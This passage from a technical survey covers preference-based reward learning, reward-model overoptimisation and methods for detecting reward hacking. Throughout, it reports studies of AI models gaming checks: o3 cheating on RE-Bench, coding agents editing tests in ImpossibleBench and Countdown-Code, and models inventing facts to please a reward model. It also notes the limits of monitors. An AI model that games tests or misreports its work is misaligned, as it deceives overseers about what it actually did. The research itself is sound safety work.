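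Learning rewards with this model requires people to be inconsistent. Suppose judges always rank reaching the flag dry above staying in the corner, and staying in the corner above falling in the water. If the best outcome is worth 1 and the worst 0, the corner could be worth 0.3 or 0.7. A route with even odds of flag and water is worth 0.5, so it is better than the corner in the first case and worse in the second. The learner can't tell which value is right from consistent answers, but can tell from how often people disagree if it knows how that frequency depends on differences in reward. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) prove in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* that the best policy can be impossible to determine if this relation (the link function) is unknown, even with only two candidates for it.

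### A PAC guarantee from preferences

With a known link function, Wang, Liu and Jin can turn an ordinary reward-based algorithm into one that learns from comparisons. Their interface sits between the algorithm and the human judges:

1. Keep a set of all reward functions that fit the answers so far.
2. When the algorithm needs the reward for a state-action pair, check whether the functions in the set nearly agree on how it compares with a fixed reference pair. If they do, return that difference.
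3. Otherwise, ask people to compare the two pairs many times, convert the share of wins into a difference in reward, and discard the functions that no longer fit.

The theorem assumes that the true reward function is in the learner's initial set and that the link function has slope at least α > 0 over the relevant range. Under these assumptions, an algorithm that tolerates small reward errors needs no more environment samples than before, and the permitted failure probability rises from δ to 2δ. In the tabular case, learning takes about H³|S||A|/ε² episodes and H²|S|²|A|²/(α²ε²) comparisons.

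For 16 tiles, five actions, H = 15 and ε = 0.1, the learner needs 27 million episodes, the same as with ordinary rewards. With Bradley-Terry judges and rewards between 0 and 1, it also needs 3.7 billion comparisons, which would take one person about 1,200 years at one every ten seconds. The number is this high mostly because the proof covers reward classes in general. Estimating each of the 80 rewards separately would still take about 47 million comparisons, or 15 years at the same rate.

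Learning rewards from comparisons of whole runs can be much harder. Over 15 steps, two runs can differ by up to 15 in total reward, and at that difference the slope of the Bradley-Terry curve is about 3 × 10⁻⁷. People almost always choose the better run whether the gap is 14 or 15, so we can learn very little about the size of the gap from their answers.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (Zhang, Wei and Ying, 2024) proves a sample bound for an algorithm that never fits a reward model, and concludes that RLHF is almost no harder than classic reinforcement learning. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) proves guarantees on regret and the final policy for an algorithm that chooses informative comparisons in batches, so that many people can answer at once. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement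 Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) extends sample bounds to feedback on several objectives, where fitting the rewards can get stuck in local optima.

No reward function fits preferences that run in a cycle, like those among the three routes earlier. Wang, Liu and Jin instead look for a von Neumann winner, a randomized policy that people prefer to any other policy at least half the time. In the route example, this policy picks each route with equal probability. They approximate such a policy by having two copies of the learner play against each other.

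### Whose objective the judgments express

In the theorems that assume a reward function, "ε-optimal" refers to the reward that produces the judgments. Suppose an accurate answer is worth 1 and a confident but less accurate one is worth 0.7, but judges add 0.5 to the second because they like confidence. They then prefer the second answer 55% of the time, and more comparisons only give a more precise estimate of that preference. If the judgments are off by up to η on any trajectory, the earlier bound of ε + 2η still applies, but the comparisons contain no information about η.

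The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes RLHF as assuming that labellers' ratings in a controlled setting match what later users want. This may be a reasonable approximation when labellers choose between two summaries, but it is weaker when they can't check the answer.

### Why a small average error is not enough

In the interface above, people judge whatever the learner encounters. Developers often collect comparisons beforehand instead, using responses from an earlier model, and fit the reward model once. Its errors on those responses may then be a poor guide to its errors on the responses the learner produces during training.

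Suppose the reward model is right about 999 in 1,000 of the earlier model's responses and overrates the rest by 1. Its average error on those responses is 0.001, but this rises to 1 for a policy that produces only the overrated responses.

Coverage connects the two numbers. For each response y, divide its probability under the new policy, π(y), by its probability in the data, D(y). If e(y) is the size of the reward model's error on y, then

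Σ π(y)·e(y) = Σ D(y)·(π(y)/D(y))·e(y) ≤ (largest ratio) × (average error on the data).

In the example, the largest ratio is 1/0.001 = 1,000, and multiplying it by 0.001 gives exactly the error of 1. The mismatch between error and regret (the true value lost) therefore comes from the change in distribution, and a test on held-out data from the earlier model can't reveal it.

A low enough average error protects every policy if every possible response has nonzero probability in the data, because no single error can exceed the average divided by the smallest probability. But with a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens (words or parts of words), there are about 10⁴⁴⁷ possible texts of 100 tokens. At least one must have a probability of 10⁻⁴⁴⁷ or less, so no achievable average error is low enough.

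The problem can appear even without training. In best-of-N sampling, the earlier model generates N responses and the system returns the one with the highest score. If the overrated responses in the example score highest, the system returns one of them 1.6% of the time for N = 16 and 95% of the time for N = 3,000. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) uses a similar argument to prove that, in some problems, the loss is at least about 0.17 times the square root of N times the mean squared error.

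### Overoptimisation curves

The usual precaution is to penalise the policy for moving away from a base model, typically the one that generated the data. The penalty is β times the KL divergence, which is the average of log(π(y)/base(y)) over the new policy's responses. The best policy under this penalty gives each response a probability proportional to

base(y) · e^(score(y)/β),

so a smaller β means stronger optimisation.

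*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three responses. The base model produces them with probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, and their true values are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward model gives a weight of 0.6 to true value and 0.4 to an irrelevant feature. If only the third response has this feature, the scores are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64. Under the base model, the correlation between score and true value is 0.82, so the reward model looks good.

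| β | Share of third response | Average score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| 0.05 | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| 0.02 | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

The true value rises at first because the gain from a small shift is proportional to the covariance between score and true value under the base model, and this covariance is positive. The true value falls once probability moves from the best response to the rare third one.

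Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured such curves for language models. A fixed "gold" reward model took the place of the human judges, and they trained other reward models on its labels. As optimisation moved the policy away from its starting point, the gold score rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, then stalled or fell. With d for that square root, the formula for reinforcement learning is

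gold score = d(a − b log d),

where a and b depend on the size of the reward model and its dataset. The score peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1).

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula also fits methods such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), which train the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. A quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the evidence supports the rise and fall more than the exact formula. Some surrogates don't produce a fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that overestimates the true reward by the same amount for every response. It still ranks all responses correctly, so choosing the best of more samples never systematically lowers the true reward.

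### Where KL penalties fail

KL divergence can stay small even when a policy makes a rare response much more likely. If the base model produces a response once in a million times and the policy produces it 1% of the time, the divergence is only about 0.08. A high enough score on that response can outweigh the KL penalty.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, work out when this defeats the penalty. They write the surrogate as true value plus error and ask how quickly the chance of a score falls as the score rises. A distribution is heavy-tailed if this chance falls more slowly than any exponential. If the base model scores above t with probability 1/t³, a policy that scores above a million once in 100,000 responses raises the average score by about 10, at a KL divergence of about 0.0003. Producing even higher scores less often can make the divergence as small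 as one likes. If only the error is heavy-tailed, policies can therefore have an arbitrarily high surrogate score and a true value no better than the base model's.

If error and true value are both light-tailed and independent, and true value has no upper limit, weakening the penalty instead makes true value grow without bound. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that independence probably fails in practice. Their heavy-tail result also shows only that bad policies exist, and training may not find them.

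They tested two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and the scores looked light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores on the larger model, but found none worth exploiting in this way. Using the best sequence 1% of the time would raise the average score by about 0.02 at a KL divergence of 13. A bounded reward prevents this failure, but overoptimisation can still occur, as it does in the three-response example, where all scores lie between 0 and 1.

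### A bound based on correlation

The χ² divergence penalizes large increases in the probability of rare responses much more heavily than the KL divergence does. It is the sum of π(y)²/base(y) over all responses, minus 1. In the one-in-a-million example above, the χ² divergence is about 100, while the KL divergence is 0.08.

*Correlated Proxies* uses it to bound the change in true reward. Let J and J̃ be a policy's average true and surrogate reward, let σ and σ̃ be the standard deviations of these rewards under the base policy, and let r > 0 be their correlation there. For every policy π that visits only state-action pairs the base policy sometimes visits,

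(J(π) − J(base))/σ ≥ (1/r) · [ (J̃(π) − J̃(base))/σ̃ − √((1 − r²)·χ²) ].

In problems with many steps, χ² compares how often the two policies visit each state-action pair, with later visits discounted. (J and J̃ include a factor of 1 − γ, so that they are averages.)

The bound works well in the three-response example. At β = 0.1, χ² is 0.67 and the guaranteed gain in true value is 0.058, compared with an actual gain of 0.075. At β = 0.02, χ² is about 36 and the bound allows a loss of 0.30, close to the actual loss of 0.27. A designer who knew r and the standard deviations could therefore tell a safe policy from a harmful one without measuring the new policy's true value. But measuring r requires true rewards for a sample of the base policy's behavior, and overestimating r can make the guarantee false. The paper also shows that there may be no policy for which the bound guarantees an improvement.

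In its RLHF experiment, which used a larger reward model as the true reward, the base policy scored 16.4, and training without a penalty lowered the score to 9.2. The best KL penalty gave 16.8 and the best χ² penalty 16.9, so using a penalty mattered far more than choosing between the two. In a simulator for insulin treatment, penalising changes in the actions chosen failed to improve on the base policy, because small changes in each dose added up to unhealthy glucose levels. Penalising changes in the states visited moved the negative reward about a third closer to zero. These figures use the best penalty strength for each method, which the experimenters could identify only because they had the true reward.

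### Pessimism

R-MAX assumes the best about anything it hasn't tried, because it can go and find out. A learner with a fixed dataset can't, so it should assume the worst. Suppose it computes a lower estimate L(π) for every policy that is never above the true value V(π) and at most w(π) below it, and picks the policy π̂ with the highest L. For any other policy π*,

V(π̂) ≥ L(π̂) ≥ L(π*) ≥ V(π*) − w(π*).

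The uncertainty about π̂ no longer appears, so the data need to cover only one good policy, not every policy the learner might choose.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, show that a χ² penalty has this effect. They measure a policy's coverage by C = Σ π(y)²/base(y), which is 1 + χ². By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the reward model's average error under π is at most the square root of C times its mean squared error on the data, so C shows how much to distrust π's score. Their algorithm, χPO, changes one function in DPO to add such a penalty. The guarantee assumes that judges follow the Bradley-Terry model with rewards between 0 and R, that the set Π of candidate policies contains the best one under the penalised objective, and that the differences in reward implied by these policies are at most B. With probability at least 1 − δ, and with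 the penalty strength tuned for a comparison policy π*, the loss relative to π* is at most a constant times

B·e^(2R) · √( C(π*) · log(|Π|/δ) / n ),

where n is the number of comparisons. A plain fit without pessimism needs C to be small for every candidate policy.

This guarantee has the PAC form, except that it compares the learned policy with a well-covered policy instead of the best one. It requires too many comparisons to be practical for large models. With R = 1, B = 2, C = 2 and a billion 16-bit parameters, guaranteeing a loss of at most 0.1 takes about 500 trillion comparisons, ignoring constants. The exponential factor comes from the Bradley-Terry model, where large differences in reward are hard to measure. Huang and colleagues prove that covering a single good policy isn't enough when no reward function fits the preferences.

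An example in the paper shows how pessimism helps when data are scarce. Suppose there are 1,000 comparisons and the base model gives a decent response, worth 0.5, half the time. Two rare responses each have a probability of 1 in 2,000, and one is worth 1 and the other 0. Everything else is worth 0. About 14% of the time, neither rare response appears in any comparison, and the reward model may then swap their values. If it does, a policy trained with a KL penalty of β = 0.05 gives the worthless rare response 96% of the time and loses 0.48 compared with always giving the decent one. Even with the best β, it loses 0.03. With a χ² penalty, the loss stays below 0.01 for any β from 0.01 to 0.1. In a more elaborate example in the paper, the KL penalty fails at every strength.

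| Method | Guarantee | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | True value grows as the penalty weakens | Light-tailed error, independent of an unbounded true value |
| χ² penalty with known correlation | Lower bound on the change from the base policy | The correlation is correct, and the base policy visits everything the new one does |
| Pessimism on a fixed dataset | Near the best well-covered policy, with high probability | Correct preference model and a suitable set of candidates |
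| New comparisons during learning | ε-optimal for the judges' reward, with high probability | Known link function, true reward in the learner's set, and enough judges |

*When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) extends pessimism to comparisons of whole trajectories, also with a high-probability guarantee.

### What recent experiments find

More comparisons help slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model the true rewards of responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, no method can improve on the base model by more than

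σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM))),

where p is the share of all responses that are suitable for a given prompt. With p = 1 and a large enough K, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises this limit by only 37%.

In the experiments, a reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the judgments, and models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learned from them. The highest gold score that best-of-N reached grew about as √(log M), clearly more slowly than √M. For the smallest model, log M fitted almost as well. The theory is also simpler than the experiments, because in it comparisons help with a new prompt only if the same responses suit that prompt, whereas the real reward models had to generalise to new text.

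Other studies from 2026 find that overoptimisation persists with newer kinds of reward. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained models on scores from written grading criteria. On medical questions unlike those in training, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the surrogate score kept rising, to 72%. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026), the gold score levelled off and didn't fall, but 41% to 66% of the gain in surrogate score was not matched by a gain in gold score. One of the paper's reward models gave higher scores to confident details, and the policies trained on it invented facts about nonexistent entities in at least 97% of tests.

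Collecting new comparisons on the policy's own responses improves coverage, but the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that repeatedly retraining the reward model brings diminishing gains. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) presents a method that aims to find the best policy within the range the data support. In simulated tests, the method reached a higher gold score than five alternatives.

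Gold models make these experiments possible, but the experiments measure only how far a reward model departs from its judge, not how far the judge departs from what people want. In the RLHF experiment of *Correlated Proxies*, the researchers didn't train a policy directly on the judge's "true" reward as a benchmark, because they found that a policy could hack that reward too with enough optimisation.

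## Checking a trained system for reward hacking

Every bound on the true loss depends on a number that can't be calculated from the surrogate alone, such as η, an angle or a correlation. The designer therefore has to look at what the trained system does. Six steps help, and the designer has to prepare the first before training starts.

The evidence on these steps comes from deep networks and language models without PAC guarantees. It shows how far surrogates diverge from true objectives in practice, and how often people notice. It doesn't refute any theorem, because a system can have a PAC guarantee for a surrogate and still fail completely at the real task.

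### Hold out a measure of the true objective

The designer judges success in a way that isn't used in the reward. For the robot with the faulty water sensor, a person could watch from the side of the grid. The robot fails the check if the surrogate reward and the observer disagree, as they would about the route through the deep pool, which scores 0.98 on the surrogate and 0 from the observer.

The number of runs needed to test a policy doesn't depend on the environment's dynamics. If every run ends in success or failure, Hoeffding's inequality shows that 921 independent runs are enough for 99% confidence that the true success probability is at most 0.05 below the observed share. This gives a lower bound on the policy's value but doesn't show that the policy is near-optimal, since the best possible value is still unknown. It also can't settle an objective such as "never step on water", because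 no finite run can confirm that the objective was met.

The check also misses any fault that the held-out measure shares with the surrogate. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave coding agents 154 hard programming problems and hid 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten. A solution that passes the visible tests but fails a hidden one is suspect. On the 145 problems with clear specifications, three commercial agents produced nine such solutions, but four were legitimate attempts that failed a single hidden test. Three partial solutions from Claude Code passed every test. The hidden tests came from the same collection as the visible ones, so they had the same gaps.

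### Plot it against the surrogate during training

A test at the end of training can show that something went wrong, but plotting the surrogate and held-out scores during training also shows when it happened. The warning sign is a surrogate score that keeps rising after the held-out score has levelled off or started to fall, as in the overoptimisation curves for reward models.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) presents a small environment in which the curves for both the surrogate and the true reward are exact. A language model has to combine given numbers into a target number and write its answer in a program that comes with a test. The surrogate reward is 1 if the test passes. The true reward is 1 if the arithmetic is right, according to a separate check that is never used in training. The two rewards can differ because the model can edit the test and the problem.

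Of eight models trained directly on the surrogate, six got better at the arithmetic and two learned to pass the test without solving the problems. In a second experiment, the researchers fine-tuned models on about 15,600 worked examples before reinforcement learning. Only 1.2% of the examples contained cheating, but two models that had not cheated before did so on 80% to 90% of problems at their peak during training, and on over 96% in the final evaluation. Another model, Llama 3.1 8B, stayed near zero. As cheating spread, true reward levelled off in some models and fell in others. The researchers had followed the common practice of keeping every example that passed the test, but filtering with the surrogate can't remove cheating that the surrogate fails to detect.

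A clean early stretch of the curve is weak evidence that a system won't hack its reward later. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes an experiment in which models working on programming problems tried to cheat during roughly the first ten training steps, failed, and turned to solving the problems properly. When that stopped earning reward, they went back to cheating and succeeded. Successful cheating dominated the rest of training, and a designer who stopped plotting in the middle phase would have missed it.

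Using the held-out measure to choose a checkpoint (a saved version of the policy) also makes the measure less reliable. Suppose 20 checkpoints all succeed half the time, and the designer tests each on 100 runs. The best of the 20 will succeed in about 59 of its runs on average, just by luck. The chosen checkpoint needs a fresh set of runs to estimate its true success rate.

### Inspect the highest-scoring runs

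Successful reward hacking raises the score, so it tends to appear among the top runs. A run is suspicious if it looks too good, for example if a robot reaches the flag in fewer steps than the shortest route that avoids water would take.

METR, an organisation that evaluates what AI models can do, used this method on OpenAI's o3. According to METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), its staff read the runs with abnormally high scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. They then read every run in the three groups of tasks where they had found cheating, and found far more of it. Many attempts to cheat had failed, so checking only high scores had missed them. On one task, o3 eventually cheated in every run.

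The method doesn't work when scores have a ceiling. On HCAST, METR's other set of tasks, many runs only pass or fail, so a successful cheat gets the same score as an honest pass. METR had another model flag suspicious runs there and reviewed them by hand. It found cheating in 0.7% of o3's HCAST runs, compared with about 30% of its RE-Bench runs. METR suggests that the rate may be higher on RE-Bench because o3 could see the whole scoring function, though the tasks were also harder and the surrounding software was different.

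METR also compared the two methods on runs by an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Checking high scores revealed three cases of cheating and the monitor found four. Two cases were found by both methods, so there were five in total. The standard capture-recapture estimate, which assumes that the methods miss cases independently, is six. But both methods would probably miss a subtle cheat that earns an ordinary score, so the real number could well be higher.

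Measuring how much cheating a monitor misses requires runs in which the model is known to have cheated. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) produced such runs by changing the tests in two coding benchmarks to contradict the task descriptions, then telling models to follow the descriptions. An honest solution fails these tests, so any model that passes has cheated. Monitors caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on short algorithmic problems. On tasks from real software projects with many files, Claude Sonnet 4 caught 42% to 50% as a monitor, and Claude Opus 4 caught 57% to 65%. If a designer's sample contains three cheating runs and the monitor catches each independently with probability one half, it has a one in eight chance of flagging none of them.

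GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the software tasks when one expected result was wrong and on 54% when two tests contradicted each other. It cheated on only 2.9% of the algorithmic problems with one wrong expected result. No honest solution could pass these tasks, so the rates don't measure how often the model cheats in ordinary work.

Even a careful human reader needs a rule for what counts as cheating, because reading a file or searching the web may be fine on one benchmark and forbidden on another. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) separates three questions: what shortcut was available, what the agent did with it, and whether the score still supports the claim about ability. The first two are separate because an agent can come across a shortcut and ignore it.

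METR warns that using the monitor's verdicts as a training penalty also rewards cheating that the monitor can't detect, and suggests repairing the scoring function instead. Once the policy trains against a monitor, the monitor is part of the surrogate reward, so the absence of flags is no longer independent evidence that the policy isn't cheating.

### Decide how to count the runs that cheated

After finding reward hacking, the designer still has to decide how to score the runs where it occurred. Suppose a robot makes 100 runs. It reaches the flag dry in 60, goes through the pool to the flag in 30 while the sensor reads "dry", and fails in the other 10. Its success rate is 60% if the designer counts the pool runs as failures, 86% if the designer drops them, and 90% if the designer counts them as successes.

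The choice made a much bigger difference when METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR was estimating the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the evaluation or using strategies that the task disallows, and it detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same standard software.

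| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Drop | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

Counting cheating as success reports the surrogate. Counting it as failure is closer to the true objective, since the model didn't do what the task asked, but it may underestimate what the model could have done honestly. Dropping the runs sounds neutral, yet it left no data at all for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. (OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. METR reports that it didn't change its conclusions as a result.)

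### Vary the optimisation pressure

A surrogate that is harmless for a weak learner may be harmful for a strong one. The designer can test for this by training several versions of the system with different amounts of capacity, data or computation. If the stronger versions score higher on the surrogate and lower on the held-out measure, the surrogate is failing.

In their classic study *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt built nine flawed surrogate rewards in four simulated environments. They trained networks on them, varying the number of parameters by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

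| Environment | True objective | Surrogate | True reward as networks grew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Short commutes, little acceleration | Penalises acceleration too little | No drop |
| Traffic | Same | Penalises lane changes too little | Sudden drop |
| Traffic | Same | Uses average speed instead of commute time | Sudden drop |
| Traffic | Same | Measures speed only near the merge | Sudden drop |
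| Epidemic policy | Balance health, economic and political costs | Counts health too little | No drop |
| Epidemic policy | Same | Ignores political cost | Sudden drop |
| Atari game | Points with smooth movement | Counts smoothness too little | No drop |
| Atari game | Points | Rewards survival, penalises shooting | No drop |
| Blood glucose | Low cost of treatment | Low health risk | Drop, but not sudden |

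In the traffic simulation with average speed as the surrogate, small networks let the car they controlled merge onto the highway, but larger ones stopped it on the ramp. The many cars already on the highway then didn't have to slow down, which raised the average speed, but the passengers on the ramp stayed stuck and the average commute got longer. Nothing in the smaller networks' results indicated that this change would happen.

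The check can miss a sudden drop in true reward, because the drop may happen just beyond the largest version the designer trained. Whether a drop appears can also depend on whether the designer increases network size or training length. In the Atari game, underweighting smoothness did no harm as networks grew, but longer training on a surrogate of that kind lowered the true reward. Pan and colleagues also found that surrogate and true reward were positively correlated in most cases, including on the trained policies' own runs, so designers still need to check the true reward even when the correlation is good.

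They also tried to detect bad policies without measuring true reward, by comparing each policy's actions with those of a smaller, trusted policy. Each detector they reported had at least one task on which it ranked a bad policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one in fewer than 60% of comparisons, where random guessing would give 50%.

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four pairs of language models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. It used eight settings in which an unintended action earns a high score, such as recording an invalid sale to meet a quota. The rate of such actions rose in every pair, by 32% to 170%. Part of the increase may reflect greater ability more than greater inclination to cheat, because some of the earlier models struggled to get far enough in the complicated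 settings to cheat. Letting models reason for longer had a weaker effect. All six models tested cheated more at high reasoning effort than at low, but the error bars overlapped for three of them, and every model had at least one setting where the rate fell.

A model's instructions and tools can affect how often it cheats as much as its training does. In *ImpossibleBench*, changing the instructions from loose to strict cut GPT-5's cheating on one set of algorithmic problems from 92% to 1%. On the software tasks with contradictory tests, giving it the option to stop and ask for human help cut its cheating from 54% to 9%. But such changes don't always work. METR found that telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference on one RE-Bench task. A designer should therefore run the check with the instructions and tools that the deployed system will have.

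Checking a system only on its training task can also miss wider effects. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues cite *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (Monte MacDiarmid et al., Anthropic, November 2025) and another study as evidence that rewarding exploits in training can make models more likely to sabotage code and oversight and to deceive people when using tools. On a smaller scale, Khalifa and colleagues found that cheating learned on their arithmetic game carried over to ordinary programming problems.

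### Audit the scorer

A scorer that rejects correct solutions makes the system look worse than it is, and training on its scores discourages correct work. If the scorer accepts wrong solutions, the system can learn to produce them.

SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard test of AI coding, consists of 500 problems from open-source projects, and a solution counts as correct if it passes the project's tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 138 problems that o3 didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the audited problems (about 82, or 16% of the benchmark). In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details of one particular solution, and in 18.8% they checked for functions that the description never mentioned.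 OpenAI also found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce some of the reference solutions or exact details of the problems, so a model might pass from memory.

A designer can't estimate how often a scorer wrongly accepts a solution by auditing only the runs it marked as failures. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026), which reviews 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures, acknowledges this limit. Reward hacking occurs among the runs marked as passes, so the designer has to sample those as well.

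OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but later audited it too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports OpenAI's audit, estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. An automated pipeline identified 200 broken tasks, and human reviewers identified 249. They differed most over tests that check too little and let incomplete solutions pass. The reviewers considered this the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% for the pipeline, so the automated audit was weakest on the kind of error that matters most for reward hacking.

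By the reviewers' figures, about 25% of tasks have some other main fault, usually one that makes a correct solution fail. If it were impossible to pass those tasks without cheating, the highest pass rate without cheating would be about 75%, but the best pass rate had reached 80.3%. Some of the faults must therefore be mild, or some models passed by luck, memory or copying. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking service Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models had copied existing solutions.

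A designer can also test a scorer by giving it work whose correct score is known. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) does this with ready-made submissions. In its survey of nine benchmarks, one scorer checked only the form of an answer or the agent's own report of success, while most compared actual values.

*MBABench-2.0* (2026) tested a model that grades financial spreadsheets. For each of 109 criteria, it made one spreadsheet that met the criterion and one with a planted error, and the grader judged each spreadsheet three times. The grader wrongly rejected a clean spreadsheet in 1 of 327 verdicts and missed a planted error in 11 of 327. Ten of these 12 mistakes were on spreadsheets that it judged correctly the other two times, so a majority vote would have fixed them. The other two were on the same spreadsheet, which a majority vote would still get wrong.

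A scorer's low error rate on planted mistakes may not carry over to the trained policy's outputs, just as a reward model's low average error on old data may not, so the designer needs to audit those outputs too. A small audit can't rule out a substantial error rate, even if it finds no errors. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that a check of 25 out of 748 scored items found no sign of the scorer accepting wrong answers, but that the true rate could still be as high as about 13%. Lowering that limit to 1% would take 300 to 400 items with no errors, depending on the statistical method.
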